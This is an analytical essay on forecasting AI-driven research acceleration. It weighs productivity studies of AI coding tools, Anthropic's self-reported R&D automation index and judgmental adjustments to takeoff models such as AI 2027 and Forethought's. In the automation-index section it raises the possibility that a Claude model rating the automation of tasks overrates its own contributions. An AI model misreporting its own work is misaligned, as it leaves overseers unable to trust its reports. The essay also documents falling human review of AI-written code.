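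We can also put the assumptions behind the tenfold estimate into the formula of Korinek and colleagues. Suppose cognitive work costs almost nothing, all other workers become 6 times as productive, and equipment doesn't improve. With σ at 0.5, total factor productivity rises to about 4.1 times its old level, compared with 1.13 times in the extreme scenario. More capable AI thus accounts for a factor of about 3.6. The remaining factor of 2.4, from 4.1x to 10x, reflects multiplying the gains in full, adding manual workers and focusing more narrowly on physical output.

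Neither method explains the highest growth forecasts. Cunningham's list runs from Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to 30 points in *GATE*, although one of *GATE*'s developers, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years. Growth of 30% a year for a decade would make the economy almost 14 times as large. To reach that size through productivity gains alone, AI would have to make every task people do about 80 times as productive, even with σ at 1. With σ at 0.5, no gain would be enough, because equipment that doesn't improve limits the total to 6.25x.

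*GATE* reaches such rates because output pays for more chips, the chips run more AI workers, and those workers raise output again. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* identifies this expansion of the AI workforce as the main driver of explosive growth, because an economy can add AI workers far more easily than human ones.

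## Do measured gains on single tasks add up to faster research?

So far, gains in finished output are much smaller than gains on single tasks. Studies that follow AI-assisted work from coding to the final product find that the gain shrinks along the way, partly because people still have to check the code and decide what to release. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software development, because AI companies publish few measurements of their research.

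### From lines of code to released software

The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, between 2022 and 2026. It used Microsoft's internal records and public traces of AI use to identify when each developer adopted each of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete an assigned task alone. It then compared that developer with a similarly active one in the same week of the previous year. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

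| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3x |

The 2.8x for commits is the 180% increase in coding activity that the paper's abstract reports. The figure for each later stage already includes any gain carried over from earlier stages. A forecaster who multiplied the figures for commits, pull requests, projects and releases as if they were separate effects would get about 14x, although developers released only 1.3 times as much software.

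Older tools also increased lines of code far more than releases. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, well below the 0.5 and 0.61 that other models assume for tasks in general. If both inputs had equal weights, even unlimited output from one stage would multiply the next stage's output by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. But Demirer and colleagues calculated the 0.25 from the shrinking gains themselves, so it isn't independent evidence that human work causes the loss.

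Counting releases can understate progress, because a team that publishes monthly may keep to that schedule even if each version contains twice as many improvements. It can also overstate progress, because a release may be of no use to anyone. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need more time to find them.

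The need to find users matters less for AI research, because a lab can use its own tools and discoveries immediately. The study also leaves out most internal software, such as the code labs write for their experiments. Its 1.3x figure therefore shows how much of a gain can disappear, but it isn't an estimate for a lab.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the outcome using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

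Some of that increase may have happened for other reasons. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then removed company-wide trends by using other developers at the company whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group.

| Method | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Raw increase | 2.09x |
| Each developer compared with their own past | 1.72x |
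| Same, with company-wide monthly changes removed | 1.46x |
| Comparison only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI | 1.14x and 1.18x |

He and colleagues use 1.46x as their main estimate. The last row comes from two statistical methods, and the 1.18x estimate isn't statistically significant. These methods may underestimate AI's effect, because they treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as a general trend even though AI use was rising at the same time. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use.

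The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

The company absorbed the extra code largely by changing how it did reviews. Total pull requests, which also reflect growth in staff, rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Pull requests with such comments therefore rose only from roughly 8.3 to 9.3 per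 developer per month, so nearly all of the doubling in pull requests per developer came from ones that no person commented on.

Two measures gave no sign that the extra code was bad. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow soon after AI-written changes. But these measures can miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify. Counts of pull requests also leave out design work and mentoring, and they don't measure how much the code accomplishes. He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than an industry average, since the company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. In repositories started before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only about 12%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

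Human review is declining in AI research too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces, though this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. But among "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%. At Anthropic, human review has become the constraint on coding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

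AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

### Trials and surveys of individual productivity

Randomised trials should give the clearest estimates, but the best ones cover old tools. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials at large companies, in which a random subset of 4,867 developers received an early AI autocomplete tool. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

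METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, had the opposite result, with experienced open-source developers taking about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A larger trial with newer tools began in August 2025 and gave an overall estimate of a 6% speed-up. But METR called the new data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed many of the people who benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't time tasks reliably when developers ran several agents at once. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

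METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. The median reported gain in speed was higher, at 3x, according to *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026). The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes that would have taken days by hand, but if the dashboard wasn't worth days of work, the gain in value is much smaller than the gain in speed. METR doubts that even the gains in value are as large as respondents reported.

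Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimate of 2x for coding uplift is within this wide range. But in AI Futures Project's own model, doubling coding labour increases the output of experiments by only about 12%, using the values from the earlier table of coding gains and holding compute and research taste fixed.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic has published more of these figures than most companies, but they are all self-reported. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This figure doesn't measure how quickly research advances. An 80% share could mean that output grew fivefold, if people write as much code as before and AI adds four times that amount, or that output stayed the same, if AI replaced four-fifths of what people used to write. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was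 responsible for about 90% of pull requests by the end, while output per developer had risen to about 1.5 or 2 times its old level.

A newer measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, covers more than coding. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person involved). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" a task at AL4, where it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5.

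*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. No outside group has confirmed those ratings, and a model may overrate its own contributions.

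Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't determine a multiplier. Suppose it is a share of the time research used to take. If AI reduced that time to zero and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). For research to go twice as fast, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast.

Anthropic's statements about its overall pace are more informative for a growth multiplier. In April 2026, the company put AI's effect on that pace "well short of" a doubling, while in the second quarter, merged code per person was 8 times its earlier level. Staff surveyed for the system card of its Claude Mythos Preview model reported a productivity gain of about 4x. These figures measure different things, but as in the GitHub study, the amount of code increased more than overall progress did. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as useful, so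 its modest estimate of overall progress is somewhat more credible than its larger numbers.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A modest gain in research speed could still grow if it produced better models, which then sped up research further. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this loop can accelerate by itself, without more staff or chips, by multiplying three quantities:

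return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

Acceleration sustains itself if the return to research, the capability gained from more efficient algorithms, and the research effort gained from greater capability multiply to more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year, so they set the return to research at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Capability rises by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, or each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Each point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, which is the threshold they give. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

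Their estimate of the actual gain, 9% per point, relies on the 4x from Anthropic's staff survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI. Spreading a 4x gain over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would take a total gain of about 9.4x. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely too high. The 1.4x to 2x from METR's survey would give only 2% to 4% per point.

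The 9% is also an average, and the latest models may contribute more than earlier ones did. If the whole 4x gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, rather than 3 times. If research inputs kept tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a 4x gain would exceed it. But inputs may now be growing faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. A total gain of 2x spread evenly over the 16 points would fall short of the threshold in all of these cases.

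### Why partial automation can't settle the question

The low pass-through today is compatible with forecasts of a high multiplier under full automation, because all these measurements come from work in which people still do some of the necessary steps. Consider a process with two equally weighted stages and the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimate. If AI makes one stage 10 times as productive, total output rises to about 1.26 times its old level, but if it makes both 10 times as productive, output rises 10-fold. The elasticity is the same in both cases, so someone who expects a very large gain from full automation should also expect small gains now.

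The results are evidence against multiplying task gains today. Faster coding, better debugging and longer working hours mostly produce more code that waits for review or chips, so a forecaster should treat them together as extra coding labour, as the production models do.

Future data could better test whether human work is the main constraint. If it is, the pass-through should rise as AI takes over the later stages. AI has begun to take over code review at the company He and colleagues studied, and it may also have begun to take over research judgement. In Anthropic's own comparison of decisions by researchers and AI, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research budgets goes to capital instead of staff. If AI came to lead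 nearly all of a lab's research while algorithms improved hardly any faster, human bottlenecks could no longer explain the low pass-through. A shortage of experiment compute would then be a likely cause, and multipliers such as AI 2027's 25x would be much harder to defend.

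## When is a final expert adjustment justified?

A final expert adjustment is a change forecasters make to a calculated result, using their judgement, before they publish it. To justify one, a forecaster needs to identify a specific fault or omission in the calculation and have some basis for the size of the correction. Published takeoff forecasts usually give reasons for their adjustments but seldom explain their size.

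### Four kinds of adjustment

Forecasters adjust their results in four ways, which need different evidence:

- They correct for a named omission. A model that leaves out AI's help with making chips, for example, will make slow takeoffs look too likely. The forecaster has to check that nothing else in the model already covers the omission.
- They discard an implausible result. This requires a stated limit that the result exceeds, so that other people can check it.
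- They weight several methods. The forecaster needs a reason to trust one method more than another, and has to know whether the methods share data or assumptions.
- They widen the uncertainty to allow for errors that nobody has found yet. The best guide to how much wider the range should be is the size of past errors in similar models.

### AI 2027's changes from 5.8x to 5x and from 417x to 25x

Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their multiplier for the superhuman coder by 14%, from 5.8x to 5x. The cut is small compared with their 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x, and it hardly affects their dates. For example, if people alone would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, and the multiplier rises exponentially to 25x as the work progresses, starting at 5x instead of 5.8x lengthens the step by about two weeks.

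They didn't estimate how much each of their reasons should change the figure. One reason could support a much larger cut: a longer list of the same kind had produced 417x, about 17 times the 25x they settled on. If all twelve factors behind the 417x were too high by the same proportion, each was about 26% too high, and the coder's five would multiply to only 1.8x instead of 5.8x. If the error was entirely in the seven later factors, there is no reason to cut the 5.8x. A cut to 5x makes sense only if nearly all of the error was in the later factors.

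Rejecting the 417x was reasonable, but the reason they gave, that it "feels too high", is hard for anyone else to check. A better reason is that 417x is inconsistent with their own assumptions. Their step-by-step method implies an exponent of about 0.6 on labour when the number of chips is fixed. With that exponent, 900 times as much labour makes research 900^0.6 ≈ 59 times as fast, even if the extra workers never duplicate each other's efforts. Bringing everyone up to the level of the best researcher multiplies this by their factor of 2.5, giving about 150x.

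The forecasters then gave the 417x figure no weight and relied on the two methods that produced 26x and 24x. The table shows what a weighted average on a logarithmic scale would have given.

| Weight on the 417x | Combined multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 25x |
| One-fifth | 44x |
| One-third (all methods equal) | 64x |
| 38% (weights based on the published intervals) | 73x |

The last row gives more weight to methods with narrower intervals, as statisticians often do when they combine measurements. Here that favours the method the forecasters trusted least, because multiplying many supposedly independent factors produces a misleadingly narrow interval. Giving the 417x estimate no weight is defensible if the list is biased upwards, because averaging would keep part of that bias in the result.

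The forecast also includes estimates by outside forecasters from the company FutureSearch. For the step from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 years from the simulation. For the next step, three gave one year, compared with 0.3 from the simulation. Kokotajlo and Lifland published these numbers but kept their own. Weighting the two sets of estimates equally on a logarithmic scale would have lengthened the two steps to about 0.4 and 0.55 years.

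### Forethought's range of 2x to 32x

Forethought had to choose an initial speed-up for ASARA, which supplies 900 times the labour of today's researchers at the same skill level. Davidson and Houlden collected the following estimates.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Interviews with five researchers, asked directly for the total | 10x |
| The same interviews, asked about each source of gains | 28x |
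| AI 2027's survey on working with less compute | 21x |
| AI 2027's lists of gains | 5x for the superhuman coder, 417x for the superhuman AI researcher |
| Thought experiment about a smaller, slower lab | Large, with no number given |
| Simple production function | 15x |

They chose a range of 2x to 32x with a median of 8x. The distribution is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so the speed-up is equally likely to fall between 2x and 4x, 4x and 8x, 8x and 16x, or 16x and 32x. They chose low values because AI systems that arrive before ASARA may already have found the easier improvements, leaving ASARA less to gain, and because they wanted to err on the conservative side.

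The four numerical estimates have a geometric mean of about 17x, leaving out AI 2027's lists, which describe systems with different skills. The chosen median is less than half of that. The distribution also gives a one-in-three chance of a speed-up below 5x, the lowest number in the table. A range this broad is sensible because the estimates are less independent than they look. The same five people supplied the 10x and 28x estimates, and AI 2027's forecasters supplied the 21x, 5x and 417x estimates.

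Wanting to be conservative is a weaker reason for a low median. A low estimate is cautious for someone worried about exaggerating AI progress, but not for someone who has to prepare for a fast takeoff. A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing an unbiased median and letting readers decide which errors would be worst for them.

The argument about easier improvements may also enter the model twice. Forethought uses it to lower the initial speed-up, and also lowers r, the measure of returns to research, from 1.7 to 1.2 because returns worsen as software improves. It then notes as a limitation that earlier AI systems could leave r lower still. One cause can legitimately reduce both the starting pace and the later acceleration, but the forecaster has to work out how much of the loss belongs to each. Forethought doesn't show how much of the reduction to 8x comes from this argument, so readers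 can't tell whether it has counted some of the loss twice.

### How the AI Futures forecasters depart from their model

AI Futures Project publishes its model's output alongside the personal forecasts of the people who built it. The table shows how the personal forecasts differed in December 2025 and August 2026. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with Kokotajlo and Lifland, published his first set in August.

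| Forecaster | Arrival of the automated coder | Takeoff after that |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median moved from late 2030 to mid-2032, and 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085 | Chance of superintelligence within one year raised from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60% |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median unchanged, with more weight on very early and very late dates | Faster |
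| Lifland, August 2026 | Later | Faster |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | One month earlier and slightly more certain | Faster |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Chance by January 2030 cut from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80% | Very short and very long takeoffs both less likely |

Lifland moved his dates later mainly because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and because it assumes that the supply of training data keeps pace with algorithms, although data could become a bottleneck. He made takeoff faster mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing hardware and with the wider economy. These gains take longer to arrive than software gains, so he changed the three-year probability much more than the one-year probability. In December he also mentioned that labs could shift to research that needs less compute. These are good examples of named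 omissions, and the pattern of his changes fits his reasons, though he didn't calculate how large the changes should be.

In December, Kokotajlo felt that the automated coder was at most five years away, and noticed that this clashed with his model. He mostly deferred to the model but widened his distribution, giving 9% to dramatic change by the end of 2026 and 6% to no AGI even by 2050. He also had private information, which readers can't check, that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines, and he expected his next update to go in that direction. But if a forecast already reflects everything a person knows, they shouldn't be able to predict which way it will move next. He wanted to allow for this information but also to err toward later dates out of caution, and caution isn't evidence about when something will happen.

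When AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026, it applied some of its judgement through the model's inputs. Kokotajlo had shortened the time horizon he required of an automated coder because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Changing an input affects the forecast just as a final adjustment does, but readers are less likely to notice it.

AI Futures Project improved its approach in August by moving two of Kokotajlo's outside considerations into the model. In December he had given some weight to AI revenue and had wanted a reliable trend for coding uplift. The project can now use either one, as well as time horizons, to set the automated coder's date. If he still adjusted the result for revenue or uplift, he would count the same evidence twice.

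All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is some evidence for the dates, because he chose the inputs before seeing the results. But all three depend on the same projection of how quickly compute and algorithms will improve, so an error there would shift all the dates together. His one-month change came from comparing real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. That comparison includes AI's effect on research speed, which is closely related to coding uplift, so he probably counted some evidence twice here too.

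Halstead turned his reasons for adjusting the takeoff forecast into explicit rules, which can be tested against those reasons in a way that an adjustment made purely by eye can't. To allow for AI's help with hardware, he gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. To allow for unknown steps that can't be rushed, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. The cap halves the probability of takeoffs longer than five years, because half of the simulations have a ten-year maximum or none. He had written that accounting for hardware would make such takeoffs "quite unlikely". If the model gives them a 40% chance before the cap, they still have a 20% chance after it, which suggests that the cap may be too weak.

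### The case for adjusting

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to AI 2027's takeoff forecast, stating that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They consider this unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Nearly every factor in their calculation was chosen by judgement, so the forecast would still depend on judgement if they published the product unadjusted.

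An implausible result is also evidence against the inputs. If a forecaster is confident that a multiplier above 150x is impossible, and a set of inputs gives 417x, they should doubt the inputs, even if each looked reasonable separately. This inference doesn't require special insight into AI, but it depends on having good grounds for the limit.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows that people's forecasts of a model's inputs can imply a very different result from the one they give when asked directly. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast some of the inputs to an Epoch AI model that estimates when transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) will arrive. With these inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 for superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records)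 and 65% for experts. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. The odds implied by these direct answers were lower by factors of about 29 and 10.

The participants hadn't adjusted the model's output, but replacing it with their direct answers would have amounted to an adjustment. The gap between the two doesn't show which numbers were wrong. The participants had forecast only some of the inputs and could reasonably have doubted the others or the model's structure. They could also have failed to think through what their own inputs implied. A forecaster who finds a gap of this size should look for its cause before choosing either number or a compromise.

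### The case against adjusting

The main danger is anchoring, where the answer a forecaster expects affects how they judge the evidence. Someone who expects a multiplier of about 25 will readily accept a calculation that gives 26 and look for faults in one that gives 417. AI 2027's forecasters mostly used their takeoff model as a sanity check on a scenario they were already writing, so they had a story in mind when they judged the model's results. AI Futures Project has acknowledged that its members may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views when they chose inputs for the August 2026 update. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the output of a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

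Adjustments can also hide a faulty calculation. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of AI 2027's timelines model, which forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. One complaint was that the forecasters had subjectively adjusted their final dates for factors outside the model and given little explanation.

Another complaint was that the forecast made judgement look like calculation. The forecasters had fitted a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, and it suggested that AI would match the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the curve had informed these ranges. Titotal withdrew an accusation of falsehood after finding the ranges in a table, but still thought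 the presentation was misleading.

Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI had multiplied the speed of research by about 0.6 in 2022, a 40% slowdown. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters blamed this mostly on a programming error and wrote that the fit to the past looked much better after they fixed it. Correcting the error delayed the median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months. All the fixes together, including those prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, moved the forecast from the simpler of their two methods from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

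The forecasters rejected titotal's broader conclusion that people shouldn't base decisions on such models. They argued that people have to make choices that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They also said they don't trust the model completely and combine it with other evidence.

Lifland's adjustment is evidence both for and against adjusting a model's forecast. In April 2025, the model gave him a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he published 2030 because he suspected the model contained unknown mistakes. It did, and correcting them moved the dates later, as he had expected. He now considers 2030 the better forecast, though only the arrival date can confirm this. But his adjustment left the mistakes in the model, and someone had to compare the model with the past to find them.

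Once forecasters fix an error, they should shrink any adjustment they made for undiscovered errors. If Lifland had kept his full delay of more than a year on top of the corrected model, he would have corrected for the same mistake twice. He said in December 2025 that he wanted a smaller adjustment for the new model, which he and his colleagues had tested more thoroughly.

### Evidence from company forecasts

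The best evidence on adjustments comes from businesses that predict product sales, because they make thousands of forecasts and soon learn how accurate they were. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Staff started with a statistical forecast and changed it when they thought they could improve it. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the companies.

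Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. People probably made large changes when they knew something important that was missing from the software's forecast, such as a planned promotion, and small ones when they reacted to random movements in sales. Upward adjustments helped less often than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

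*Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) compares models' and managers' forecasts of catalogue sales and coupon use. A simple average of the two did better than either alone, because each tended to catch things the other missed. *Improving the Voluntary Integration of Statistical Forecasts and Judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) tests ways to discourage needless changes to statistical forecasts. People made fewer of them when they had to explicitly request each change and give a reason for it.

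These findings transfer only partly to AI takeoff. A sales team can compare last month's adjustments with last month's sales and learn whether it tends to be too optimistic. Nobody can do this for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which will happen at most once. The companies also started from statistical models fitted to past sales of the same products, while takeoff models rely on guessed parameters. When the same people guess the parameters and adjust the result, averaging the model's forecast with their own removes less error than it did for Blattberg and Hoch, because the same mistaken beliefs can affect both forecasts.

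Even the direction of the likely bias is unclear. Sales staff may have reasons to hope for high sales, but a forecaster of AI progress could lean towards fast takeoff out of concern about the risks, or towards slow takeoff for fear of looking foolish. The result about large adjustments also needs caution, because a large change at the companies often reflected specific knowledge about a coming event, while a large change to an AI takeoff forecast may only reflect a strong opinion.

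The advice to avoid small changes and write down reasons transfers better because it doesn't depend on knowing the outcome. A change from 5.8x to 5x, or a one-month shift in a forecast that spans decades, is too small to matter given the uncertainty, and it can suggest a precision that the forecast doesn't have.

### A worked record of one adjustment

An adjustment is easier to check if the forecaster records it in a fixed form. The example below adjusts the 15x from Forethought's simple production function to account for Forethought's argument that earlier AI systems will already have found the easier improvements.

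| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted figure | 15x for ASARA, compared with the pace of 2020–2024 |
| Reason | AI systems before ASARA will have found some of the easier improvements |
| Size | Multiply by 0.5, assuming that these systems put software one year ahead of its old trend |
| Adjusted figure | 7.5x |
| Overlap with existing factors | Forethought's estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find may include part of the loss |
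| What would reverse it | Software is no further ahead than its old trend when ASARA arrives |

With Forethought's β of 0.25, the growing difficulty of finding ideas multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(−0.25) at each doubling of software. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so being one year ahead means four extra doublings:

15 × 2^(−0.25 × 4) = 7.5

AI would put software a year ahead if it doubled the pace of progress for one year, or made it 1.5 times as fast for two years. The forecaster can express uncertainty by using other values, such as half a year ahead, which gives about 11x, or two years ahead, which gives about 3.8x. The 7.5x from assuming one year ahead is close to Forethought's median of 8x, but that assumption is only illustrative, so the match doesn't confirm either number.

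The β of 0.25 depends on an r of 1.2, which Forethought lowered from 1.7 to account for worsening returns. If that reduction already covers the loss of easier improvements, the forecaster should calculate β from 1.7 instead, which gives a β of about 0.18 and an adjusted figure of 9.2x. One version of Forethought's model simulates the gradual improvement from today's AI to ASARA. It already includes the progress made along the way, so applying the adjustment there would count that progress twice.

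In the last entry, the forecaster commits to a test. Researchers can track how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If that amount falls no faster in the years before ASARA than it did in 2020–2024, earlier AI systems haven't used up extra improvements, and the forecaster should return to 15x. If it falls fast enough to put software two years ahead, the forecaster should go down to about 3.8x.
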